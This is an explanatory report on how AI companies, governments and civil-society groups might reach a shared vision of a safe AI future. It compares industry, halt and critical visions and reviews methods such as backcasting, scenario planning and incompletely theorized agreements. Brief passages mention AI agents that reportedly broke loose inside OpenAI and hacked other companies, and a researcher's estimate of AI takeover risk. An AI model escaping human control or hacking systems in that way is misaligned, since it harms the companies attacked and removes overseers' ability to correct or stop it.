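# How Conflicting Stakeholders Can Reach a Shared Vision of a Safe AI Future

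## The conflicting pictures of a safe AI future, and what a shared vision would be

AI companies, governments and civil society groups disagree about what a good future with advanced AI would look like, as well as how to get there. The dispute centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "superintelligence" for AI in general, so official American statements need careful reading.) Some parties want to build superintelligence, some want nobody to build it, and some think the whole subject distracts from harm that AI already does. None of them can settle this alone, because companies build the systems, governments can permit or forbid them, and civil society groups influence what voters and legislators will tolerate.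 A shared vision would be a description of a future with AI that all of them want, or could at least accept.

Nearly all the parties want AI to be "safe", but they mean different things by the word. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American policy texts, and a model could meet either one's standard of safety while failing the other's. Under the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a safe system keeps unintended harms, including discrimination, within acceptable limits in ordinary use. Under SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, safety mainly meant that a model would not cause mass casualties, including human extinction, or huge financial damage.

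Wang calls safety a boundary object, a concept loose enough that different communities can work on it together while each keeps its own meaning. This looseness let President Biden's 2023 executive order cover civil rights, job disruption and biosecurity in one document, but it also leaves open whose safety is at stake. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, pressed that point at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain when she asked whether it is not existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes.

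### The main pictures in late 2026

The leading companies want to keep building AI, with safeguards. On 30 November 2026, two of them published pictures of the future that also include limits. One was *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Amodei expects very large gains in medicine, science and poverty reduction. He calls a stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first and believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

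He wants to slow down instead, through legislation that would require risk assessments, independent tests and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable successors) and tie the pace of development to progress in safeguards. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable new model may help improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own, and it has postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January.

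OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote the essay, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* They reason that if people cannot understand an AI, they may be unable to control it, even if it is perfectly aligned and pursues exactly what its makers intended. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

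Even people inside the companies disagree about whether humans would stay in charge. *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, an older overview of hoped-for futures, describes most people at the labs as supporting a vision of "helper AIs" that do what humans want. Some of them see this as the end goal, but more see it as a stage on the way to something else, perhaps to autonomous AIs that act on their own judgement. Even helper AIs may not keep humans in charge, since people who let AI decide more gain an edge over people who supervise it closely, until nobody supervises much.

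Critics call plans that let AIs take charge "handoverism." In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz notes that the alignment researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak both speak against it, but he finds no worked-out alternative at any lab. He considers every alternative at least as doomed as handoverism, except not building superintelligence.

Governments start from other concerns. US President Donald Trump cites the danger that China will catch up as a reason for lighter rules, according to InfoCom, and Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* describes him as strongly against any binding AI regulation. The American public leans the other way. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if these slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Some members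 of Congress also disagree with the president. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) briefly reviews other states' AI policies up to 2025. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk and puts stricter duties on the high-risk ones. China ties AI to its national development plans to promote social stability and economic modernisation. Russia wants independence from Western platforms, and Brazil treats AI as a precondition of progress. Britain's AI Security Institute works on misuse and bias as well as catastrophic risks from frontier models.

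The groups that want a halt expect superintelligence to disempower or kill humanity if anyone builds it under present conditions. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year since Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (user name So8res) published the book of that title. The events it lists include AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and began to hack other companies in July. In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed these calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, but wanted practical solutions to follow.

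A halt on superintelligence could still allow other powerful AI. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark calls for binding standards like those for medicines. Companies could still sell controllable tools for science and health care, but nobody could build superintelligence until it met the standards, which may never happen. Some people on his side never want superintelligence built, while others only oppose building it now. Commenters on his post argue that both groups would take the same steps for now.

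They disagree more sharply about what to do if the race continues. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) prefers a global pause. Failing that, he wants safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their lead lasts and spend the time on alignment research. He opposes the view that each such company must stop, regardless of what its rivals do.

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) rejects the direction of the whole industry and regards talk of extinction as a distraction from real harm. In its vision, research follows the needs of communities rather than market demand. Members of marginalised communities help frame the problems, share authorship and are paid for their work. They may also conclude that nobody should build a given system, even if engineers could.

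### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Scholars of science and technology call pictures of this kind sociotechnical imaginaries. Sheila Jasanoff defines them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can bring about. An imaginary is more than an opinion because agencies, budgets and laws already depend on it.

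Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the imaginaries of three camps by closely reading one manifesto-like text from each. They chose *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for the people who fear extinction; the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen, for the accelerationists; and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022) for the critical scholars. They analyzed each text using the same four sets of questions.

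| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Humanity must first survive, by way of strict limits or a halt | Growth and abundance, driven by ever more technology | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Social order | All of humanity loses if superintelligence is misaligned | Builders and entrepreneurs create progress; regulators obstruct it | Communities lead, and power and resources shift towards them |
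| Science and technology | A source of discovery, and of destruction once AI does the research | A solution to every material problem | Never neutral, and not always the answer |
| Room for human choice | A narrow window for a global "off switch" | Free markets lead to prosperity if governments keep out | Grassroots action can change a course that otherwise deepens inequality |

Oldenburg and Papyshev found that the texts share a structure despite these differences. Each presents the future as bound for catastrophe, plenty or injustice unless people adopt its author's remedy. Oldenburg and Papyshev call this determinism and object that it narrows the choice of policies. They prefer regulation that adapts to observed results. If they are right, determinism is a further obstacle to a shared vision, besides the differences between the camps, because people who see only one solution have little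 to bargain with.

The analysis relies on one text per camp, though, which cannot show what the camp's members believe. Andreessen also wrote for himself, while the other two texts come from organisations. The claim that something will happen unless people act is a conditional forecast and may be correct, so "determinism" is a strong word for it. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their analysis as a snapshot and did not trace how such narratives reach policymakers.

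National pictures also differ. Researchers interviewed 40 experts from industry, government, academia, media and civil society in Germany, the US and China, and in all three countries they heard about an AI race and a fear of being left behind. German government bodies, industry associations and NGOs hoped that well-regulated innovation would bring digital sovereignty. Industry groups and unions emphasized cooperation across sectors and borders more. In the US, government and industry promoted a race for dominance, and the companies also pictured themselves as central to regulation.

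By contrast, academics and NGOs in Germany and the US described AI more soberly, as a tool for which humans are accountable. "A hammer does nothing," one American said. Chinese interviewees described AI as a trustworthy solution to problems such as inequality and crime, but they worried about the supply of chips and about investors who want quick returns, and they looked to the central government to keep the sector safe. No NGO staff or journalists took part in China, so the Chinese results reflect the views of industry and universities. The picture of AI as a race is the only one common to all three countries, and it sets them against each other because each wants a different winner.

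### Wanted, expected and possible futures

A vision describes a future that its holders want. A forecast states what somebody expects, and a scenario describes a possible future that planners use to test their plans. Forecasts and scenarios can both describe futures that nobody wants. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, makes a forecast in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) when he puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. His account of how such a takeover could unfold is a scenario. OpenAI's wish that people remain in control is a vision. Someone who calls superintelligence inevitable is making a forecast, so replying that it is undesirable does not address their claim.

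Joint visioning is a structured exercise in which several parties try to describe a future they could all accept. The participants can then use backcasting, which means working backwards from that future to the steps that would lead to it. For example, if they want a world in 2040 in which no AI system can escape human control, they ask what must exist by 2035 to make that possible, then by 2030, and so on back to the present.

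Parties who cannot agree on their own may turn to a third party. In mediation, the third party is neutral and helps them reach agreement but has no power to decide. Political arbitration has no settled technical meaning. Here it means a decision by an authority with a political mandate, such as a parliament or a government, between visions or demands that the parties could not reconcile. Unlike commercial arbitration, in which the parties agree beforehand to accept the award, it can result in a law that binds a company or a protest movement without its consent.

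By Jasanoff's standard, a text that everybody signs would only be the start of a shared vision, because the signatories would also have to mean it and build it into institutions. And they might share only a fear, without agreeing on the future they want. In 2023 Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI alongside people who want a halt. Tegmark then invited the chief executives of all the US frontier companies to sign a 2025 statement for a prohibition on superintelligence, and none did.

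### Forecasts, values and interests

Parties can clash because they have different forecasts, values, or interests (what they stand to gain or lose). In practice these causes overlap, but separating them is useful because evidence can change forecasts and has much less effect on values or interests.

Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", while Christiano thinks the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. Yet Christiano too recommends slowing down now, so people whose forecasts differ widely may differ less on policy. The forecasts remain far apart for lack of stated reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it, which gives opponents little reasoning to test.

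Some disagreements about superintelligence are about values and would remain even if everyone agreed that it was safe. People who had said "not yet" would drop their objection, but people who had said "never" would keep it, and Andreessen and DAIR would still disagree about who should hold power. Commenters on Tegmark's post had this kind of disagreement about consent. One thought it wrong to build superintelligence if humanity does not want it, even with no danger of extinction. Another replied that the smallpox vaccine and seat belts had also met broad opposition.

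Interests can hold a party back even when it shares both the forecast and the value. Tegmark describes an employee at a top AI company who would sign the 2025 statement but feared for his career. But interests don't explain every refusal. An OpenAI employee replied that nobody there would suffer for signing, and objected instead that the statement was vague and that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. Companies also have interests of their own. OpenAI asks for shared standards partly because a more cautious developer otherwise loses ground to its competitors.

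Independent audits show how one popular measure can cover all of this. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists policymakers, industry leaders and advocates among those calling for independent assessment.

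These supporters expect different results. Amodei sees testing and auditing as part of how companies can continue safely, while the safety experts in Common Dreams expect that his proposals, including independent testing, would not stop the most dangerous advances. They also care about different harms. Amodei focuses on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, while the Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people and protect AI companies more than the public.

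They also compete for control over the audit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors that companies select. Pankit Desai, who heads a cybersecurity firm, suspects a commercial motive behind Amodei's proposed rules, charging in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that AI companies under pressure from cheaper Chinese models want barriers they will define themselves. All these people could vote for a law that requires independent audits, but they would disagree about who appoints the auditor, what the auditor looks for, and whether a bad result stops the model.

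There are four views on how to proceed. The first is that the opponents should work out a vision together and plan backwards from it. The second is that they should agree on measures and rules without settling on a final vision, perhaps within a framework that lets several visions coexist. The third is that a political authority should decide between the visions. The White House took on a mild, voluntary version of this role with its Accord on Super Intelligence. The fourth is that everyone except the AI companies should form a coalition, as the backers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration have tried to do.

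## Working out a vision together

People who favour joint visioning want opposing stakeholders to try it before they bargain over rules. They expect that thinking about a distant date will make people less attached to their current positions, and that describing the future they want will help them see which steps towards it nobody has taken yet.

Suppose a company wants to release a model next spring and a campaign group wants to stop it. Any gain for one side on that question is a loss for the other. If a facilitator instead asks both how people should live and work in 2045, neither has a prepared position, and some of their answers may coincide. The facilitator can then ask what must happen by 2035 to make that shared future possible. Both sides might find that it depends on a reliable way to check what foreign data centres are training, and that too few people are working on one.

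Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025), in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, add that forecasts can make people passive, because asking what will probably happen distracts them from asking what they want to happen. Looking forward from the present also means following more and more branching paths, while a group that starts from one future only has to explain how people got there. Lempert and his colleagues expect people to go on disagreeing about the ideal AI future, but still think visioning is useful because it can reveal near-term policies that fit several of the futures people want.

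Including opponents also has a practical benefit. *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007) calls their involvement crucial because they hold knowledge and resources that a large change requires. *Creating a Shared Vision*, a workbook for landscape and energy planners by Bevk, Pipan and colleagues, recommends involving them early, while people still exchange views instead of entrenching their positions, but it is already late for that in the AI dispute.

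Quist also reports that an earlier researcher, Dreborg, thought backcasting most useful when the problem is complex and persistent, major change is needed, dominant trends are part of the problem, and markets cannot deal with its side effects. The time horizon must also be long enough for alternatives that develop slowly. The AI dispute fits the first four conditions well, at least for people who count the race between companies and states as part of the problem, but the time horizon is more doubtful. Planners of food or energy systems can work with several decades, while someone who expects superintelligence within a few years will think the important decisions come long before 2045.

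### The five stages of backcasting

Backcasting began in energy studies in the 1970s. In the early 1990s its users turned to sustainability and began to involve stakeholders, and a Dutch research programme on sustainable technology took up this participatory form in 1992. Quist and Vergragt (2006), in *Past and future backcasting*, later proposed a general framework for it. Teaching slides from TU Delft (2007), Quist's university, list its five stages and what each should produce:

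1. Strategic problem orientation, which produces an analysis.
2. A normative future image, which is the vision.
3. Backcasting in the narrow sense, which answers the question of what is necessary to get there.
4. Elaboration and further analysis, which produce an action agenda.
5. Embedding and implementation, which produce follow-up.

The slides illustrate the method with novel protein foods, a Dutch project on alternatives to meat. In the first stage of such a project, participants work out what is wrong with the present system and who has a stake in it. In the second, they describe the system they want, such as one in which people eat much less meat.

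The third stage covers what would have to change, which the slides divide into technology, structure and culture. The technological changes include new foods and new ways to produce them. Structurally, the livestock and meat sector would shrink and a new industry would develop beside it. Culturally, consumers would have to accept the new foods and give meat a different place in their diet. A livestock farmer might endorse sustainable food in the second stage without realizing until the third that it requires fewer livestock farmers.

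In the fourth stage, the participants work out the changes in detail and turn them into an agenda for action. In the fifth, they try to get organisations to adopt it. Quist found that the results varied considerably after five to ten years.

Researchers in Hungary applied the method to AI in the summer of 2022, with a panel from business, universities and civil society. On the first of two workshop days, the participants wrote short headlines from an ideal future. The researchers combined these into one vision, which the participants reviewed before they met again. On the second day, small groups set goals for 2060 and worked out steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025. In the vision, AI serves people's well-being within the planet's limits, and humans continue to oversee its development. All but one of the panel members were men, and all were white, which the researchers considered typical of the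 people who develop AI in Hungary.

The five stages leave many decisions to the organisers, including how far ahead to look and who writes the vision. In *Consolidating backcasting*, Kishita, Höjer and Quist found that knowledge of the method was scattered across projects, and they drew up a framework of the choices organisers have to make.

### Transformative scenario planning and Mont Fleur

Opponents may be unable to start with a future they all want. The method in Kahane's *Transformative Scenario Planning* (2018) starts instead with what could happen. In the early 1990s, Kahane worked on scenarios at the oil company Shell. Apartheid was ending, and South Africa could have moved toward either peaceful reform or civil war. The left-wing opposition there started a scenario exercise, and Kahane came in to run it.

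The exercise took place in 1991 and 1992, according to Reos Partners, the consultancy that Kahane later co-founded. A team with members from opposing camps met three times, for three days each, at the Mont Fleur conference centre outside Cape Town. They wrote stories about what might happen in the country between 1992 and 2002. According to DNA India's *Flight of the Flamingos*, they began with thirty stories and merged them into nine. Between meetings they worked out the economic, social, political and international sides of each. By the end of the second meeting they had cut the nine to four.

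In *Ostrich*, the white minority government refuses to face reality or negotiate. In *Lame Duck*, a negotiated settlement constrains the new government so much that it cannot deal with the country's problems. In *Icarus*, a popular and unconstrained black government spends more than the country can afford and crashes the economy. In *Flight of the Flamingos*, the country puts all the key elements in place and makes a successful transition.

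The first step of the method in Kahane's later book is to convene a team "from across the whole system". At Mont Fleur, the team then wrote stories meant to start a debate about what the country needed to do. Kahane recalls one participant, Liebenberg, calmly summarising the opinions of another participant, his sworn enemy Malatsi, including a phrase about the "illegitimate, racist regime in Pretoria".

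Being able to restate an opponent's view is an achievement, and it may be necessary for any later bargain. But it is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind, and the account comes from the man who ran the workshops. South Africa did avoid civil war, though negotiations, elections and many other factors contributed to that.

Mont Fleur produced explorative scenarios, while backcasting starts from a normative one, to use the terms in teaching slides from bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. Participants in backcasting must agree on what they want before the main work begins, whereas those at Mont Fleur only had to agree that a story was plausible and relevant. Enemies can both believe that reckless spending would ruin the economy without agreeing on who should own the mines. But the Mont Fleur approach leaves participants with warnings, and they still have to work out what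 steps to take.

The two methods can lead to similar results. Reos Partners describe the four Mont Fleur stories as three futures to avoid and one to work towards, so the team still arrived at something like a common vision.

This route might suit the AI dispute, because company heads and supporters of a halt have already signed the same statement about extinction. But some of the parties also disagree about which dangers are plausible. The Distributed AI Research Institute regards talk of extinction as a distraction, so it might refuse to spend three days writing stories about it.

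### Five visions of the Swedish forest

Backcasting has also worked with groups in open conflict over Sweden's forests. Small private owners hold half of the country's productive forest and private companies a quarter. Everyone has a right to walk in the forest and pick berries, and the indigenous Sami may graze reindeer across about half of the country. Swedish law gives timber production and environmental protection equal weight and leaves owners much freedom in managing their land. Policy had stalled because the parties talked past each other.

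In 2014, researchers invited 52 actors with a stake in the forest to describe the future they wanted. Twelve declined, mostly for lack of time, and 40 organisations took part. The researchers sorted them into four groups, based on earlier studies of how these organisations think about forests, and kept the groups apart. Biomass and Bioenergy included forest companies, forest owners, energy firms and state forestry agencies. Conservation included environmental NGOs and authorities. Sami Livelihood consisted of Sami organisations. Recreation and Rural Development combined outdoor and countryside interests.

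Each group had two workshops between April and June. Most took place at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, which knew the method and had no connection to forest policy. The researchers ran the discussions and drafted the visions, and the groups refined them. The researchers then compared the visions theme by theme. They published only the visions, which correspond to the first two of the five stages, and left the measures for the groups to develop later.

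Three groups each agreed on one internal vision, but the Recreation and Rural Development group could not and wrote two. The researchers had expected this group to be the least united because it combined urban and rural values. It split partly over whether a forest has value in itself or only through its uses.

| Vision | Who decides | What happens in the forest |
|---|---|---|
| Biomass and Bioenergy | Owners, much as today, with strong private property rights | The harvest grows by about 75%, to 150 million cubic metres a year |
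| Conservation | A strong state, with more power for the public | People extract timber and similar products on only half of the forest land |
| Sami Livelihood | The Sami hold a veto over intrusions on all land in the reindeer area | Forestry adapts to reindeer, for example with longer intervals between fellings |
| Recreation and Rural Development, first vision | A strong state that decides in dialogue with owners and users | Everyone continues to use the right of public access |
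| Recreation and Rural Development, second vision | Individual owners, with more freedom than today | Owners earn more from their land because the right of public access is much weaker |

All five visions include jobs in the countryside and a growing market for wood, for instance in house building. All except the Sami vision, which concentrates on reindeer herding, also include many new forest products and industries. Every group wanted more variety in how people manage forests, and four of the five visions describe a calmer debate than today's.

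Some of this agreement is superficial. The Biomass group expected new jobs from chemicals, fibres and renewable energy, while the Conservation group had in mind nature tourism and small local firms. Both want rural employment, but the Biomass group's plan requires more felling, while the Conservation group's depends on forests that tourists like to visit.

The visions conflict most over who governs the forest and what ownership permits. Three move power from the present owners to the state, the public or the Sami, while the other two leave it with the owners or give them more. The land-use targets also conflict, since it is hard to see how Sweden could harvest 75% more timber while using only half its forest land for timber.

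The researchers hoped their results would help break the deadlock and inform a new national forestry programme, but they reported no effect on policy. They also could not test whether the groups would accept a common vision, because the groups never negotiated with one another. The forestry industry was one of several funders of the research programme, though the published visions do not obviously favour it. The groups' resources affected who could attend, a mild form of the unequal power that makes some civil society groups wary of such processes.

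### Visioning exercises on AI

At least four projects have asked for desirable futures with AI. They differ a great deal in who took part.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, and the Long Run Institute held a one-day workshop in Washington in June 2024. Lempert and colleagues describe the 12 participants as business leaders, financiers, technologists, executive branch staff, policy experts and two former members of Congress, one from each party. The participants had no shared vision of a good AI future and no time to write one, so the organisers supplied two, both set in 2045.

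In *Rising Choir*, robots do most daily work, and an open-source AI tool gathers the opinions of billions of people for direct democracy. In *The Singularis*, people with and without AI implants live in harmony and work ten hours a week. Two groups each imagined that they had written a bestseller in 2045 about how one of these worlds came about. A journalist interviewed their spokespeople. Over lunch, historians presented earlier technological upheavals, and the groups then revised their accounts.

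In the morning, the *Singularis* group found a path in which patients with chronic diseases demand AI implants, regulators approve them, and the treatments gradually become enhancements for healthy people. The *Rising Choir* group spent much of the morning disputing whether its scenario was possible. In the afternoon the discussion broadened, and both groups talked about institutions and regulation. Lempert and colleagues think the history helped, but they did not evaluate this formally, and the participants may simply have warmed up by then.

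The workshop produced themes for policy but no plan. The participants wanted rules that balance innovation with the public good, new approaches to monopolies, a more flexible regulatory system and international cooperation. Most of them already had ties to RAND or the Long Run Institute, and the organisers recommended that future workshops include civil society, marginalised communities and ordinary citizens. The organisers also kept existential risk off the agenda. In *Rising Choir*, regulation and technical limits have prevented anyone from building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Supporters and opponents of a halt would therefore have had little to disagree about.

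The Global AI Dialogues consulted the public instead. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, by Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, reports on 284 laypeople in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia. Between July and December 2024, they spent up to six hours discussing either generative AI or facial processing, which includes face recognition. The organisers selected them from applicants so that each workshop had a mix of genders, ages and knowledge of AI, and paid them.

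The participants read material that experts had checked, then tried out the technology. Small groups picked a question, such as what would happen if the police adopted facial processing. They mapped the consequences, voted on which mattered most and identified who could influence them. They then described a desirable future and worked backwards to the measures needed to reach it.

Across the countries, at least 96% of the participants who discussed generative AI and at least 75% of those who discussed facial processing thought the technology could be part of a desirable future if it met certain requirements. More than nine in ten in both groups wanted legally binding rules, in some cases alongside voluntary measures. They disagreed more about whom to trust with regulation. The generative AI group particularly favoured an independent regulator, and the facial processing group rated an international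 AI safety institute highly. In Nigeria and Bolivia, participants looked to the companies that develop AI.

These results come from people who had applied to spend a day talking about AI, so the percentages may not hold for whole populations. AI companies and governments were not parties to the dialogues. The citizens could therefore ask for binding rules without hearing a company explain what it would refuse, and nobody with the power to adopt their measures had agreed to do so. The dialogues covered everyday topics such as schools, public services and policing, so they do not show what the same people would want to do about superintelligence.

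A workshop on openness in AI had a wider mix of sectors. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports 75 registered participants: 41 from universities, 15 from civil society, 11 from industry, 7 from government and one from a foundation. The dispute was over how much of an AI system its makers should release to the public, including the code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

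After a day of talks, mixed groups of seven to nine people imagined the world they wanted in ten years, then proposed actions and finally research questions. The researchers combined the results into a vision of shared prosperity, in which people develop and govern AI as an open resource that serves justice, personal agency, democratic participation and the environment. They sorted the proposals into eight areas, ranging from definitions of openness to funding.

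Most participants worked in the United States, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that poorer countries were underrepresented. The organisers had sought people with experience in open source software and open AI, or in equity, human rights, justice and sustainability. They did not seek people who want to keep the most powerful models closed for safety reasons, although such people are the natural opponents in a debate about openness.

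The fourth project, AI Pathways, required no negotiation. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes hopeful futures through its Existential Hope programme, published two reports by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. One describes a future with "tool AI", meaning powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act on their own. The other describes "d/acc", in which decentralised groups develop technology quickly and emphasise defence against its dangers.

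Petrini and Erkers interviewed experts and revised the drafts after several rounds of comments. The Foresight Institute names 26 contributors, including people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Future of Life Institute, but says they don't necessarily endorse the reports. It also posted questions about milestones in both futures on the forecasting site Metaculus and offered $5,000 in prizes for good comments.

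The reports contain ideas from people on different sides of the AI dispute, but those people spoke to the two writers and did not have to reach any agreement with each other. The list of contributors includes no government officials, and a company employee who comments on a draft does not commit the company to anything.

### Vague goals and hidden conflict

One objection to such workshops is that they produce goals everybody already accepted. Bevk and colleagues, who support the method and have tested it in four regional energy projects in Slovenia and Switzerland, acknowledge that workshops aimed at consensus often end in general goals and avoid conflicts between interests. These conflicts then surface later, when they can delay or stop the planning.

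The openness workshop fits this description fairly well. Smith and colleagues found that participants broadly agreed on the vision but diverged once they had to propose actions. One group wrote that openness must be compulsory, but also that some systems should be "closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". Some proposals called for legal protection for people who release open models, while others would hold them liable for foreseeable harm, and either law is compatible with the vision of "a shared and open societal resource".

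But the vision did have substance, because it called for a redistribution of power, which Marc Andreessen and other accelerationists would hardly accept. How general a vision sounds depends on who takes part in the discussion. An appeal for openness and social justice settles little among people who already favour both, but it would have been controversial if the organisers had invited the leading AI companies.

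A similar gap appeared in the response to AI Pathways. Nearly all the experts interviewed preferred tool AI, at least for the near term. But a commenter on the Foresight Institute's announcement had polled readers of the Effective Altruism Forum on which policy they favoured, and only one of 39 chose a ban on AI agents, the systems that act on their own. The two results are not strictly comparable, because different people answered and the ban sounded permanent. A member of the project replied that the experts mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution and might have reacted very differently to locking it in forever. The experts who agreed on tool AI therefore included people who would accept autonomous AI later, and their agreement did not settle which law should hold it back until then.

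Organisers can reply that vagueness comes from asking opponents for one text too early. A camp that first writes its own vision has no reason to soften it. The Swedish study supports this. The Biomass group wrote down a 75% larger harvest and the Sami group a veto, which put the conflict between them on paper. In a joint session, both might have settled for "sustainable forestry". The split in the recreation group would also have been easy to miss in a larger meeting.

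Bevk and colleagues recommend a similar order. Small groups draw their visions on maps, and each group then rates how well the others' visions fit with its own, on a scale from very negative to very positive. Alternatively, participants put green and red stickers on individual elements, so they can support one part of a plan they otherwise reject. The discussion should concentrate on elements with about as many green as red stickers, because these mark conflicts. Pairs of groups then negotiate, and each group has to move at least one step towards the other.

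If the groups with the most different visions negotiate first, they deal with their conflicts over several rounds, whereas starting with similar groups leaves the hardest conflicts for the last round. The vision can still become vague again at the end. In one of the workbook's closing methods, all participants assemble the final vision together and leave out anything that lacks consensus, so the choice of decision rule matters a great deal. In the AI dispute, requiring consensus could leave out the speed of development and whether anyone may build superintelligence.

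Smith and colleagues preferred not to force agreement because they thought a search for consensus can silence minorities. They describe their design inconsistently, since they also write that they first expected the groups to converge. They seldom saw participants argue openly, and found most of the tensions themselves by comparing proposals that could not easily coexist. The mixed groups produced contradictory demands and did not have to choose between them.

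Separate visions can expose a conflict, but they do not reduce it. The Swedish groups could have read each other's visions and become more hostile. Comparing the visions did give them a list of points on which they might cooperate anyway. Every vision called for more varied forests, so the researchers suggested that talks could start with managing different areas differently, perhaps by zoning. The groups could agree to that while still disagreeing about what the forest is for.

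## Agreeing on measures and rules without agreeing on the destination

People who hold the second view want the parties to the AI dispute to aim from the start for agreements like the zoning proposed for Sweden's forests. They think a common vision would take too long and isn't necessary, since people already live under many rules whose purpose they dispute. Some look for particular measures that opposing sides can support, such as audits or a slower pace of development. Others look for general rules under which very different futures could coexist.

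### Incompletely theorized agreements

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "incompletely theorized agreement" to explain how people with deep moral differences make law together. They agree on a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. One legislator may vote to protect an endangered bird because she thinks animals have rights, and another because tourists pay to see it. Similarly, states adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without settling where human rights come from.

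Researchers in AI governance have applied the idea to the split between people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry about far more capable future systems. They recommend it when the underlying disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon and a practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups could support a law against AI-generated disinformation, one to protect the next election and the other to help society still reason clearly when much more powerful AI arrives. The researchers also suggest limits on military AI, an issue on which campaigners from both groups have already worked together.

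Politicians will probably take experts more seriously when the experts present a common set of proposals. During the Cold War, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete policy goals and helped prepare the 1972 treaty. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and arguably lost influence as a result. These cases illustrate the argument more than they test it, since the missile treaty also needed two governments that wanted it.

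The researchers acknowledge several risks. The parties may never have worked out the conditions under which their agreement holds, so it can collapse without warning when circumstances change. An early deal can also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, the parties may settle on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything while hiding the dispute. The researchers therefore want agreements to name concrete actions, such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests.

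In John Rawls's related idea of an "overlapping consensus", citizens with different religions and philosophies agree on basic principles of justice, each for reasons found within their own outlook. A Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist may all believe that the state must leave people free to worship, but still disagree about which laws follow from this. Sunstein's legislators, by contrast, agree on the law and may disagree about every principle behind it.

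Rawls also wanted an overlapping consensus to be more than a truce. People keep a truce while neither side is strong enough to win, but they would keep to a principle they believed in even after they became the stronger side. This matters for AI because power could shift quickly. A company that accepts limits only because its rivals are close behind may drop them once it has a secure lead, while one whose leaders sincerely believe that nobody should rule humanity without its consent would have a reason to keep them. Outsiders can hardly tell these two companies apart until one of them is ahead.

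### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

Two groups of forecasters have tried to find out how much they agree on. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. That month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

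In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. Asterisk published the essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025. It contains eleven points of agreement.

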